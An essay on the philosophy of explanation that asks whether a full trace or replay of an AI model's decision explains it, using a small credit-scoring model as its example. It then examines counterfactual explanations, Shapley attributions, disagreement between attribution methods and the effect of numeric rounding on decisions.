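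A neural network is easy to describe in these terms. For Erasmus and colleagues, the nodes and layers are the entities, signalling is the activity, the input data and the network's configuration are the starting conditions, and the classification is the end result. They acknowledge that one could also describe the network more coarsely, or at the level of its electronic circuits, but see no need to go below the nodes unless some feature of the classification depends on the hardware. At the level of nodes, a full trace lists every part and everything it did in that run.

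However, nodes may be the wrong parts to use in an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the variables that matter in a network's computation are generally not its individual neurons or weights. Researchers have to infer these variables, as physicists had to infer subatomic particles. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that networks remain hard to understand even though researchers can repeat every experiment perfectly.

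In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli borrows the phrase "mathematical glass box" for systems like Creel's image classifier, whose calculations can all be inspected. The credit model is also a small glass box. Its trace shows that h2 was 2 and h3 was 1, but not what either of them is for.

Mechanists disagree about how much detail an explanation needs. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's model of the nerve impulse includes channels in the cell membrane that open and close, but leaves out the molecular machinery that opens and closes them, so Craver considers it only a sketch of a mechanism. Critics answer that leaving out detail can improve an explanation, or at least make it no worse. Craver asks for as much *relevant* detail as possible, so his view does not favor a full trace, which leaves out very little but does not separate the relevant detail from the rest.

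### Fewer patterns, fewer details

Michael Friedman (1974) and Philip Kitcher (1989) tied explanation to unification. Newton's laws are a standard example because they cover the motion of both planets and objects on Earth. In Kitcher's version, people explain things by deriving as many conclusions as they can from as few patterns of argument as possible, provided the patterns are strict enough not to fit just anything.

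Kitcher used this to argue that the length of a flagpole's shadow does not explain the flagpole's height. People already explain the size of objects by how they came about and what happened to them afterwards, and this pattern works for flagpoles, mountains and animals. A second pattern that derives sizes from shadows would add no new conclusions, and it could not replace the first because many objects cast no shadow.

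An objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, based on work by Eric Barnes, shows that the solution doesn't work everywhere. Newton's laws let an astronomer calculate the planets' future positions from their present ones, and they work just as well in reverse. The two patterns are equally unified, but people ordinarily think only the first explains anything.

Replaying one decision does not unify anything, because it covers only that decision. The formulas in the trace unify more, since the same few lines produce every applicant's score. Kitcher wanted explanations to use few patterns and also to reduce the number of facts that people have to accept without further explanation. A large language model does very well on the first criterion, because one procedure generates all its replies, but badly on the second, because each of its billions of weights is such a fact.

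Ayonrinde and Jaburi express a similar idea in terms of compression. Someone who understands a series of observations has a short description from which they could reproduce them or predict new ones. A short description is not enough, though, since a zip file is shorter than the original file but no easier to understand. Similarly, an engineer can shrink a trace considerably by deleting the internal values, which a replay will recompute, but this doesn't make the decision any easier to understand.

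Michael Strevens describes a more useful way to shorten an account in *Depth* (2008). He begins with everything that causally influenced an event, arranged as an argument that follows the direction of causation. Then he removes each premise that the conclusion doesn't need, and weakens the others as far as he can while the conclusion still follows. The factors that remain are the ones that made a difference to whether the event happened. If a rock breaks a window, its exact weight and speed affect the pattern of the fragments, but not whether the window breaks, as long as the rock is heavy and fast enough.

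In the credit decision, the premise that the applicant earns 2,000 euros can be weakened to "no more than 3,000 euros", because the refusal still follows. The make of the computer can be left out altogether. For Strevens, then, a full trace contains the material for an explanation but falls short of one because it also keeps details that make no difference to the decision.

Which details an explanation can leave out depends on what it is explaining. Rounding errors are far too small to turn a score of −1 into an approval, so an explanation of the refusal can ignore them. But if someone wants to know why the assistant's letter began with "We regret" rather than "Unfortunately", and the two openings were nearly tied, the order in which the computer added its numbers may have made the difference.

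Strevens needs a limit on how far a premise can be weakened. Sonic booms can break windows too, so "a rock or a sonic boom hit the window" is a weaker premise that still leads to the conclusion that the window broke, but it is hardly a better explanation. He therefore requires the possibilities that a premise allows to be similar in their fundamental physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Angela Potochnik's objection that ecologists use the same equations for very different predators and their prey, whatever the physics. Software raises the same problem, since one model can run on quite different chips, and an explanation of the refusal should hold for all of them. Strevens can reply that people may take such implementation details for granted as background, although spelling them out would make the explanation deeper.

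### An answer to a particular question

All these accounts treat explanation as a relation between a theory, or a set of causes, and a fact. Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that this was their basic mistake, because an explanation is an answer to a question, and the question depends on the context. A why-question has a topic, the fact the person asks about; a contrast class, the set of alternatives they have in mind; and a relevance relation, the standard for what kind of information counts as an answer.

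His example is the question "Why is this conductor warped?", which needs different answers depending on what the engineer asking it wants to know. The engineer may want to know why this conductor is warped while another is straight, or why it is warped now when it was straight before. The engineer may also be asking what caused the warping, or what purpose the shape serves in a power station.

Van Fraassen applied this to the flagpole problem with a story about a tower. The tower's height explains the length of its shadow, but the builder chose the height so that the shadow would be that long, so the shadow seems to explain the height. Kitcher and Salmon replied in 1987 that the builder's wish for such a shadow, not the shadow itself, explains the height. Hempel and Oppenheim had said much the same about goals in general. A person's desire and beliefs come before the action, so they can be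 among its causes, whereas the goal lies in the future and may never come about.

Kitcher and Salmon also complained that van Fraassen puts no limits on relevance. Somebody could invent a relation of "astral influence" and explain the time of a person's death by the positions of the planets. Van Fraassen can answer that current science rules this out, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that with this answer, the theory offers little guidance when scientists agree that a model is true but disagree about whether it explains anything.

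The same gap would let a lender tell every refused applicant, "We refused you because your score was not above 0." This is true, and such a score guarantees refusal. The form of the question does not exclude this answer. To reject it, someone has to insist on a particular standard of relevance, and the other accounts offer possible standards. An applicant could demand a factor whose change would have led to approval, and an engineer could demand a mechanism.

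One can use contrasts without accepting all of van Fraassen's theory. Each of the other accounts is compatible with the view that people's interests determine what they want explained, while facts about the world determine which answers are correct.

What counts as relevant can also depend on the level of explanation. Zerilli draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who said we can predict and interpret a chess computer's moves from the physics of its circuits, from the design of its program, or by assuming it is a rational player who knows the rules and wants to win. The third way is by far the quickest. A complete record of the voltages would not help an opponent who wants to know what the last move threatened.

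### Three questions about one refusal

The applicant with the input (2, 1, 1) can ask at least three different "why" questions, and the stored trace is the same for all of them.

The question "Why did the model refuse me rather than approve me?" compares two outcomes for one person. A good answer names something that, if different, would have led to approval. With the same arrears and postcode, any income above 3,000 euros would have raised the score above 0, so "because you earn no more than 3,000 euros" is a correct answer. It may not be the only correct answer, because other changes might also have led to approval.

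The answer to "Why did it refuse me rather than that other person?" depends on who the other person is. Suppose a neighbour in the same postcode also has arrears, but earns 3,500 euros. The neighbour's score is 0.5, and the model approves the loan. The two differ only in income, so income is the answer. Now suppose the other person is a colleague who also earns 2,000 euros, but has no arrears and lives outside the flagged postcodes. The colleague's score is 1, and the model approves that loan too. Income is the same for both, so the answer must be the arrears, the postcode or the two together, and this comparison can't settle which. Both answers also require facts about another person, which the applicant's trace does not contain.

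The question "Why does the system use postcodes?" compares the lender's model with one that leaves postcodes out, and is not about the applicant. The trace shows that x3 appears in two of the formulas, but that is the fact to be explained. Explaining it requires knowing what people at the lender did and why. Perhaps an analyst found that borrowers in certain districts had missed more payments, or someone copied the list from an older system. If the lender had trained the model instead of writing it by hand, the explanation would also have to mention the training data.

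This last question is ambiguous in the same way as the one about the conductor. It may be about how postcodes got into the model, or what they are supposed to achieve there. It may also be a demand for a justification. The theories of explanation in this debate are meant to cover why things happen, not the reasons that justify a decision. Even a perfect causal history of the list of postcodes might not settle whether the lender should have used the list.

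### The verdicts side by side

The table applies each account to a full replay of the credit decision, with the trace at hand.

| Account | What an explanation must do | Does a full replay qualify? | What somebody still has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction from laws (Hempel and Oppenheim) | Derive the event from true premises, including a law | Nearly, but weights are doubtful laws | A way to exclude irrelevant premises and backwards deductions |
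| Causal processes (Salmon) | Trace the processes and interactions that led to the event | Yes, as far as the steps go | Which features of the steps mattered |
| Intervention (Woodward) | Show how the outcome would change if its causes changed | No, though the stored formulas make the answers calculable | Runs or calculations with changed values |
| Mechanism (Machamer, Darden and Craver) | Identify the parts, their activities and their organisation | In part: it covers every node, but not what the nodes are for | The parts that matter and the job each one does |
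| Unification (Friedman and Kitcher) | Derive many facts from few patterns | No, because it covers one decision | A short rule that covers many decisions |
| Abstraction (Strevens) | Keep only the causal influences that made a difference | No, because it keeps everything | The removal of details that the outcome did not need |
| Answer to a why-question (van Fraassen) | Favour the actual outcome over stated alternatives, by some standard of relevance | Nobody can tell until someone states the question | A contrast and a standard of relevance |

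## The objection that a complete record is already an explanation

Most theories of explanation require something that a replay alone does not supply, such as the income at which the model would have approved a rejected loan application. But anyone with a complete record of the decision can calculate that income from the recorded formulas using simple arithmetic. An objector can therefore argue that the record already explains the decision, and that people who want more are asking for an explanation they find easier to read.

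### The whole causal history

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation* (1986), held that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. The causes of a car crash may include an icy road, a bald tyre and a drunk driver. Each of these has causes of its own, so the history also includes the building of the road and the birth of the driver's grandmother. Someone who blames the tyre and someone who blames the driver's upbringing are picking out different parts of the same history. Lewis called the full truth about that history the whole explanation, and said that any feasible answer to a why-question gives only part of it.

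On this view, even a poor answer explains a little. A doctor who says that opium puts people to sleep because of its "dormitive virtue" (its power to cause sleep) has at least ruled out the possibility that opium is inert and the merchants secretly give each patient a real sedative. A full trace rules out far more. Lewis also thought that a set of premises can explain an event by implying something about its causal history, even if no one draws the inference. The stored formulas imply the result for every possible income.

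Lewis also had an answer for an applicant who finds a full trace useless. A person can give correct information badly, for example by giving too little, the wrong sort, or so much in such disorder that nobody can take it in. Someone describing Melbourne's trams and trains can make the same mistakes, so Lewis did not consider the problem specific to explanation.

Railton's *Probability, Explanation, and Information* (1981) calls the complete explanation of an event its *ideal text*. This text covers every link in the causal network that led to the event, the mechanisms at work and the derivations of the laws involved. Nobody will ever write one, and it might be infinitely long. A statement explains an event to the extent that it reduces uncertainty about the event's ideal text. For example, "The Geiger counter is clicking because that rock contains uranium" conveys one central feature of the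 text but leaves out radioactive decay and how the counter works.

A software trace falls short of what Lewis and Railton describe, although it may be the closest anyone has come to an ideal text, since no historian or biologist can record every step of a process. The causal history of the refusal includes the people who drew up the list of flagged postcodes, but a trace in the narrow sense starts only when the applicant's data arrive. Railton's text also covers every level of analysis, so for a language model it would have to describe what groups of internal values do together as well as each multiplication.

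Railton adds that scientists want to be able to produce any part of an ideal text when they need it, rather than to write the whole text. A lender that can replay a refusal but cannot say what the postcode contributed lacks that ability.

Lewis's own account of "why this rather than that?" questions also counts against the objection. He visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. His liking for good philosophy and plenty of trains was among the causes of the visit, but it does not explain why he chose Melbourne over the other places, because it would equally have been among the causes of a visit to any of them. Someone answering "why refused rather than approved?" must likewise leave out everything that would also have happened on the way to an approval, but a full trace includes all of it.

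### The run as its own explanation

Some philosophers hold that the explanation of an event is the mechanism that produced it, so no record is necessary. Craver (2014), in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, distinguishes four uses of the word "explain". A teacher explains the nerve impulse to a class. A mathematical model in a textbook also explains it, as does the teacher's mental picture of it, in a slightly strained sense. Finally, the flow of sodium and potassium ions across the cell membrane explains the impulse, and would do so even if nobody had ever discovered it. Craver calls this last use *ontic* because it concerns things in the world rather than descriptions of them. He writes that ontic explanations "just are", and cannot be right or wrong, or good or bad.

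In the ontic sense, the refusal had an explanation as soon as the computer ran the model, even if the lender kept no trace. *Ontic Explanation Is Either Ontic or Explanatory, but Not Both* (2018) opposes this usage and contrasts it with the view that explanations are representations, which may or may not meet standards of quality.

Even if Craver is right about the word "explanation", his view gives little support to the claim that a trace is one. A trace is a text, and he judges texts by how well they represent the *relevant* parts of the world. A doctor who lists yellow fingers among the causes of a smoker's lung cancer has given a flawed explanation, even if the smoker does have yellow fingers. Craver also thinks an accurate description may explain nothing. Snell's law gives the angle at which light bends when it passes from air into glass, but it does not explain why light bends.

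Erasmus and colleagues could have used the strong ontic view to defend their claim that neural networks are explainable, since on that view the claim is true if any networks exist. They decline to, because they think this would make the claim irrelevant to the debate about explainable AI, where people want explanations that somebody can state.

### Whether complexity can destroy an explanation

Erasmus and colleagues argue instead that making an explanation more complex never stops it from being an explanation. They test this on four accounts of explanation, starting with the account on which we explain an event by deducing it from laws and facts. For example, a steel ball rolls across a table because magnetic fields attract iron and somebody has brought a magnet close. A physicist could replace that one law with several more detailed laws that together imply it, and add the friction and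 the distance. The argument would be longer, but its conclusion would still follow from laws and facts, which is all this account requires.

They treat causal processes and mechanisms in the same way. Two sound waves cancel each other out if one is an inverted copy of the other. A more detailed description of the waves adds processes and interactions, but these are still causes. Similarly, a biologist who adds molecules to a diagram of how cells make proteins makes it harder to read, but the diagram still shows a mechanism.

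The argument is weakest for Hempel's statistical explanations, in which the premises make the event probable. Suppose a patient's mutated BRCA1 gene makes breast cancer likely, and researchers then learn a further fact that makes it unlikely. Erasmus and colleagues say the explanation becomes less successful but remains the same kind of explanation. By Hempel's standard, though, it would no longer explain the cancer. A better reply would be that the explanation failed because of what the new fact was, not because of the added complexity.

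If the argument works, an 18-layer network that classifies mammograms is as explainable as a steel ball, and its complexity only makes it harder for people to understand. Erasmus and colleagues point out that people can explain things they do not understand, and that this is part of how they learn. In their view, critics of opaque AI need *interpretation*, which turns one explanation into another that is easier to understand.

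An explanation can be simpler if it covers fewer cases. For example, a network that has learned to remove the minus sign from any number returns positive numbers unchanged. Similarly, among applicants who have arrears and live in a flagged postcode, the credit model approves those who earn more than 3,000 euros and refuses the rest.

To explain why the mammogram network is usually accurate, they cite its training procedure and its training data, which included 41,479 mammograms. A trace of a single run contains neither the procedure nor the data. Their argument therefore supports the claim that networks can be explained from everything people know about them more than it supports the claim that a trace is enough.

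Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, accepts their conclusion for all four accounts but objects that they left out unification. The unification account favours few premises, so complexity in the premises counts against an explanation. The mammogram network needs a separate premise for every weight, and all its conclusions are about breast tissue, so Prasetya concludes that it is not explainable in this sense.

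A large language model supports a wider range of conclusions, but it still needs a huge number of premises. Prasetya allows an exception if the weights follow from a smaller set of principles. The short training program that produced the weights does not meet this condition, because it also needed the training data, and 41,479 images contain far more numbers than a network of this type has weights.

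This reply shows that the result from Erasmus and colleagues depends on which accounts of explanation they chose. It doesn't refute them, because unification has its own difficulties, as Prasetya acknowledges. Prasetya suggests replacing the question "Are AI systems explainable?" with "In what sense are they explainable?"

### The peg and the board

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that a complete physical description can fail to explain even a simple fact. *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* (Sober, 1999) gives a version of his example, in which a board has a round hole 1 inch across and a square hole 1 inch wide. A cubical peg, 15/16 of an inch on each side, goes through the square hole but not the round one. Geometry explains why, since the peg is narrower than the square hole but measures about 1.33 inches from corner to corner, which is too wide for the round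 one.

Someone could in principle deduce the same result from a description of every particle in the peg and the board. Putnam denied that this deduction explains the result, because it buries the relevant facts in a mass of irrelevant ones. The deduction is also less general than the geometrical explanation, which works for any rigid peg and board with these dimensions, whether wood or steel.

A full trace of a large network resembles the description of the particles, so Putnam's argument seems to count against the objector. But Lugg, in *Putnam on reductionism*, answers that someone can still insist that every such deduction explains, and concede only that some explanations are not *revealing*. Sober agrees that explaining too much is different from not explaining at all. It is a mistake to say that the peg fits because it is green, he argues, because its colour has no effect on whether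 it fits, whereas the particles do have an effect, even if Putnam finds them uninteresting. Similarly, if different brands of cigarettes contain different carcinogens, a chemist who identifies the one in a smoker's brand helps to explain that smoker's cancer.

Putnam did not mind whether people called the particle-level account a "terrible" explanation or no explanation at all. He thought a more general explanation is objectively better because scientists look for laws. Sober replies that scientists look for laws about particles too.

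I think Sober is right about the particles, but a trace may contain green paint as well.

The credit model altered to ignore postcodes still stores x3 = 1 in this applicant's trace, next to the arrears that led to the refusal. In such a small model, a reader can see that x3 never appears in the formulas. In a large network, almost every input feeds into almost every later value, so a quick look at the formulas doesn't show whether a particular input affected the decision. Creel found the same difficulty with the image classifier, where tracing every step did not show how much each one contributed.

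The objector can reply that each step's contribution also follows from the complete record, which is true for a deterministic program. The disagreement is then about whether someone who has the record also has everything that follows from it.

### What understanding adds

A student can memorise the axioms of mathematics without knowing the many theorems that follow from them. Theories of understanding are attempts to describe what a person in this position lacks.

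According to Erasmus and colleagues, most recent theories hold that understanding requires an explanation plus something that depends on the person. The theories differ on what that something is. De Regt requires the explanation to rest on a theory that its users find intelligible. Strevens requires the person to be in the psychological state of grasping a correct explanation. Kareem Khalifa also uses the term grasping, but for a cognitive state much like scientific knowledge. Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016), instead lists abilities such as following someone else's explanation, putting it in one's own words and working out the answer in a similar case.

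Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, argues that people can teach one another to grasp a model and can check whether someone has succeeded, which counts against the objection that all this is a matter of how people feel. One test is whether a person can work out what would follow if the inputs were different. Another, from de Regt, is whether they can anticipate results without calculating them.

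Linear models, which multiply each input by a fixed weight and add up the results, do well on these tests. Each weight is the amount the output changes when its input rises by one unit, whatever the other inputs are. The credit model has only three inputs but is harder to grasp, because you can't tell from the −2 in front of h2 how much arrears count against an applicant without also working out h3. Räz adds that even linear models become harder to grasp as they gain inputs, so understanding comes in degrees.

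Wilkenfeld's *Functional explaining* (2014) defines explanations as whatever brings about understanding in the right circumstances and in the right way. This seems to exclude a trace that nobody can take in, though the objector could say that the right circumstances include a reader with unlimited time. Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* (2019) links understanding to the ability to generate a lot of useful information from a small, accurate representation.

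An explanation must be useful as well as small and accurate, because a zip file is also small and accurate. Suppose the lender has records of 10,000 applicants who all have arrears and live in flagged postcodes. A zip program replaces repeated strings of characters with short pointers to their first occurrence. Unpacking the file restores only the same 10,000 records. The repeated strings may have little to do with how the model treats applicants. The rule "approve anyone who earns more than 3,000 euros" is far shorter than the zip file. It gives the right decision in all 10,000 cases and for the next such applicant, and a loan officer can apply it without unpacking anything.

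### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematicians also have complete records that few people can follow. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by having a computer check more than a thousand cases, and Georges Gonthier later produced a version in which a computer verified every step. Erasmus and colleagues cite Gonthier's proof as an example of a deduction too long to hold in mind. They suggest looking for a simpler route from the same premises to the same conclusion.

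A much longer proof appeared on 20 November 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's AI model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026).

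Someone who read one line per second without a break would need about 197 days to finish the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. A 76,000-line version, which would take about 21 hours at the same speed, followed on 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein (November 2026) confirmed it by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Both versions establish that the hypothesis is true, but a proof checker cannot determine whether a reader of either one would learn *why* it is true.

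Two months earlier, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had insisted on this difference. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Terence Tao and colleagues (September 2026) accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, the real goal of mathematics. They said AI companies harm the subject by treating famous problems as benchmarks.

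The parallel with AI decisions is imperfect because theorems have no causes, so a mathematical explanation cannot be information about a causal history in Lewis's sense. But in both cases a computer can confirm every step without anyone understanding the whole. Mathematicians may still find ideas in a machine-checked proof that they can explain to one another, just as an engineer may find an explanation of a decision by studying its trace.

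### If the objector keeps the word

Much of this dispute is about the word "explanation". Putnam would disagree with Erasmus and colleagues about whether to call a full trace an explanation, but they agree that a long deduction can be correct and still not give people what they need.

If a complete record counted as an explanation, explanations would be very easy to produce. Railton admits that, on his account, even the remark that an ideal text contains more than a hundred English words conveys a little explanatory information. He tolerates this because he ranks the remark at the very bottom of his scale. On the objector's usage, a lender that stored every trace could truthfully say that it had an explanation for each refusal, even if nobody there could tell an applicant whether the postcode had counted. Lenders could then satisfy a law requiring them to explain their decisions with little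 more than good record-keeping, unless the law also specified what applicants should be able to do with the explanation.

Even in the objector's usage, a decision can be verified without being explained. With a zero-knowledge proof, an applicant can confirm that the lender correctly applied the rules it committed to, without seeing those rules. The proof checks the calculation at least as well as a replay does, but the applicant learns almost nothing from it about the causal history of the refusal. Like the doctor's remark about opium, it only rules out some alternatives, such as an employee secretly overriding the score.

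The objection is therefore strongest for someone who has the full record and is free to study it. But that person still has to choose which hypothetical runs to consider and work out what the record implies about them.

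## Finding what made the difference by changing the run

Someone who can repeat a run exactly can also repeat it with one thing changed, and this is the most useful way a replay can help explain a decision. If the original run gives a score of −1 every time and the altered run gives 1, the change must have caused the difference, because everything else was the same. A lender can make this comparison for any decision it can replay, whereas a doctor can never treat the same patient twice under identical conditions, once with a drug and once without it.

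### One change at a time, and why it can fail

The refused applicant earns 2,000 euros a month, has arrears and lives in a flagged postcode. The table shows what happens when somebody changes these facts and reruns the credit model.

| Change | Input | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 1) | −1 | Refused |
| No arrears | (2, 0, 1) | −1 | Refused |
| Unflagged postcode | (2, 1, 0) | −1 | Refused |
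| No arrears and unflagged postcode | (2, 0, 0) | 1 | Approved |
| Income of 3,500 euros | (3.5, 1, 1) | 0.5 | Approved |

Paying off the arrears doesn't change the decision, and neither does moving to an unflagged postcode. An investigator who tried only these two changes would conclude that neither fact mattered, yet an applicant with the same income, no arrears and an unflagged postcode gets the loan. Together, h2 and h3 take 2 points off the score of anyone who has arrears, lives in a flagged postcode, or both. Either fact is enough to get this application refused, so removing just one makes no difference. Similarly, if two people throw rocks at a window at the same moment and either rock would break it, the window still breaks if only one of them throws.

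The remedy is to change factors together as well as separately. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) gives a rule for models that take two kinds of input, such as an image and text. The tester gives the model each input alone and compares each answer with the model's answer to both together. If only one input reproduces the joint answer, that input was decisive. If each input reproduces it alone, either was enough. If neither does, the model needed both. By this rule, either mark was enough to get the applicant refused.

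The number of possible joint tests grows quickly with the number of inputs. Three inputs, each with its actual value and one alternative, give 8 combinations, but 20 inputs give more than a million. For a large system, someone has to choose which combinations are worth testing.

The applicant asked whether the postcode counted. Answering "Changing it would not have helped you" would be true but misleading, because if the applicant pays off the arrears and applies again, the model will still refuse them for their postcode alone. Two applicants who have no arrears and differ only in postcode show its effect. The model approves (2, 0, 0) and refuses (2, 0, 1).

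### Ruling out the arithmetic

All this assumes that only the input changes. If the altered run also uses a different machine or number format, differences in rounding may cause a new decision.

In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) measured this risk by varying the arithmetic while keeping models, records and decision thresholds fixed. With strict 32-bit arithmetic, a language model with 4 billion parameters made the same 204,204 decisions on three GPUs as in a 64-bit reference run. TF32, a faster setting that rounds numbers more coarsely before multiplying them, flipped 41 decisions on one GPU and 39 on another. Only about 38% of the people affected on either GPU were affected on both.

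Rounding error can flip a decision only if the score is within that error of the threshold, so only borderline cases are at risk. Coarser number formats can have much larger effects. When Zhang and Chu ran a model with 24 billion parameters in an 8-bit format, it selected 54% of people in an employment task instead of 45%. The safe procedure is to rerun the unchanged input first, on the same machine and with the same settings that will be used for the altered input.

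If the model samples randomly, the comparison needs to be repeated with many different seeds. Suppose the lender's assistant refuses an applicant in 60 of 100 runs with arrears on file and in 55 of 100 without them. With the recorded seed alone, it might refuse the applicant with the arrears and approve them without, which would make the arrears look decisive even though they barely change the odds of refusal.

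### Searching for the smallest change

An applicant may ask which change would have been enough to alter the result, rather than what a particular change would do. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) propose answering with a *counterfactual explanation*. It gives the values of some variables that led to the score, and other values that would have led to a different score if everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the change in values is as small as possible.

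They find such changes by turning the training procedure around. Training holds the data fixed and searches for weights. Their method holds the weights fixed and searches for an altered input x′ that makes this sum small:

λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's actual input, f is the model, y′ is the desired score and d measures the distance between the two inputs. The first term penalises missing the desired score, and the second penalises moving away from the person's actual input. The computer raises λ, the weight of the first term, until the score is close enough to y′. Searches from different starting points may end at different answers, and Wachter and colleagues suggest that several answers may be more helpful than one.

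At least two changes would have reversed the applicant's refusal: earning slightly more than 3,000 euros a month, or clearing the arrears and living somewhere else. Which change is smaller depends on how the distance measure d compares an extra 1,000 euros a month with a paid debt and a new address. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the variable's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies between people, so that changes in widely varying variables count for less. For a yes-or-no fact such as arrears, however, this deviation is 0 unless exactly half of the people have them. Since dividing by 0 is impossible, the lender would then have to choose a weight itself.

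Their tests show that a poor choice of distance can produce absurd answers. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. The dataset codes race as 0 for white and 1 for black, but the first search produced values such as 0.3 and −1.0. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the answer for one student was an earlier grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4.

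A better distance measure brought the grades back to normal. But the answers Wachter and colleagues got for black students still required them to be white and to have a certain exam score, such as 33.5. This is useless as advice, though it is good evidence that the network's predictions depend on race.

The method also treats the variables as independent, though they may not be. For example, a person who takes a better-paid job may have to move, and the new postcode may be flagged. Wachter and colleagues accept this limitation because accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to the public. They note that calculating changes in several variables together can make the result more realistic.

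A counterfactual leaves out how the network gets from input to score. Zerilli argues that an incomplete explanation may still be enough to judge whether a decision is justified, if it lets people track the system's behaviour. But a single counterfactual helps little with that. A lender could truthfully tell every applicant like this one that earning more than 3,000 euros would have changed the decision, and never mention postcodes.

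### Dividing the score among the inputs

Feature attribution assigns each input a number for how much it contributed to the result. A popular version uses Shapley values, which come from a 1953 method for dividing a game's winnings among cooperating players.

The calculation compares the refused applicant with a baseline applicant, here someone who earns 4,000 euros, has no arrears and lives outside the flagged postcodes. The baseline applicant's score is 3, so the attributions must account for a difference of −4. Starting from the baseline, we switch the three facts one at a time to the refused applicant's values and note how much each switch changes the score. We repeat this for all six possible orders and average the changes for each fact.

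Reducing the income from 4,000 to 2,000 euros lowers the score by 2 points, whatever the order of the changes. Adding arrears lowers it by 2 points if the postcode is not yet flagged and has no effect if it is. Each case occurs in half of the orders. The Shapley value is the average effect over all orders, so it is −2 for income and −1 for arrears. By the same reasoning, it is −1 for the postcode.

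Unlike the one-at-a-time test, this calculation attributes part of the refusal to each mark. But its results depend heavily on the baseline. Income contributes 0 if the baseline applicant earns 2,000 euros, but +1 if the baseline applicant earns 1,000 euros, which counts in the actual applicant's favour. If the baseline is a neighbour who earns 2,000 euros and has no arrears, all three contributions are 0, because the model gives the neighbour the same score and also refuses them.

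Attributing the decision instead of the score changes the numbers again. With the 4,000-euro baseline, switching income turns approval into refusal in four of the six orders, so income receives two thirds of the responsibility, compared with half for the score, and the two marks receive a sixth each. All these figures are correct, but for different questions, and the baseline is the point of comparison.

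### When attributions disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of the practitioners interviewed had encountered conflicts between these methods in their daily work. In 86% of responses to an online study, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that many disagreements arise because the methods compute different quantities. Besides the baseline, an important choice is how to treat a fact that the calculation has not yet switched on. Suppose half of past applicants were (2, 0, 0) and half were (2, 1, 1), and the lender uses the altered credit model that ignores postcodes. One approach fills in each missing fact from all past applicants, whatever the known facts are. It gives arrears −1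 and the postcode 0. Another uses only applicants who match the known facts. Since everyone in a flagged postcode had arrears, the postcode now reveals the arrears, and each gets −0.5, even though the model never uses the postcode.

That second answer may interest someone who wants to predict refusals from postcodes, but it is a bad answer to the question of what the model uses. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* proposes conditions that the rule for missing facts should meet, while *GRANITE* (2026) looks for regions of the data where different explanations agree. Splitting applicants by postcode would work for the original credit model, where arrears take 2 points off the score outside the flagged postcodes and none inside them. This explains the refusal better than a −1 for each mark, because it shows that the two penalties aren't added together.

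Even a fully specified attribution can fail to show an applicant what would change the decision. For example, a simpler model could subtract 1 point for arrears and 1 for a flagged postcode. An applicant who earns 2,500 euros and has both marks would score −0.5 in both this model and the original. With a baseline of someone on the same income with neither mark, the Shapley values would also be the same: 0 for income, −1 for arrears and −1 for the postcode. But clearing the arrears would raise the score to 0.5 in the simpler model, which means approval, and leave it at −0.5 in the original.

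In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that this problem is general for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output at the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model just adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the attribution it would get on its own. Shapley values have both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from the baseline to the actual input.

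Suppose a user sees only the attributions and wants to know whether a score rises or falls with income near a particular applicant. The theorem shows that, for any rule that guesses from the attributions, the worst-case chance of recognising a rising model and the worst-case chance of recognising a falling one add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. The proof leaves the model unchanged near the applicant and changes it farther away, where it still affects the comparison with the baseline. Suitable changes there can produce any attribution.

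The theorem assumes that the baseline reaches outside the region of interest and that the models considered are flexible enough to vary in this way, as neural networks are. It doesn't apply to linear models, which most attribution methods describe correctly. It is also a worst-case result, so the methods might have worked better on trained networks than it implies.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether attributions revealed which direction to change an input and whether the output was sensitive to that input. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that examine only the model's slope near the input sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images.

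The proposed remedy is to define the question and rerun the model many times. In one example with 10 inputs and a limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 runs detect a relevant sensitivity more than 90% of the time and never produce a false positive. That many runs is practical for a credit model, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a later method, is designed to fall outside the theorem. It learns scores that matter only relative to one another, so they are neither complete nor linear. Separate tests are still needed to show whether the scores are right.

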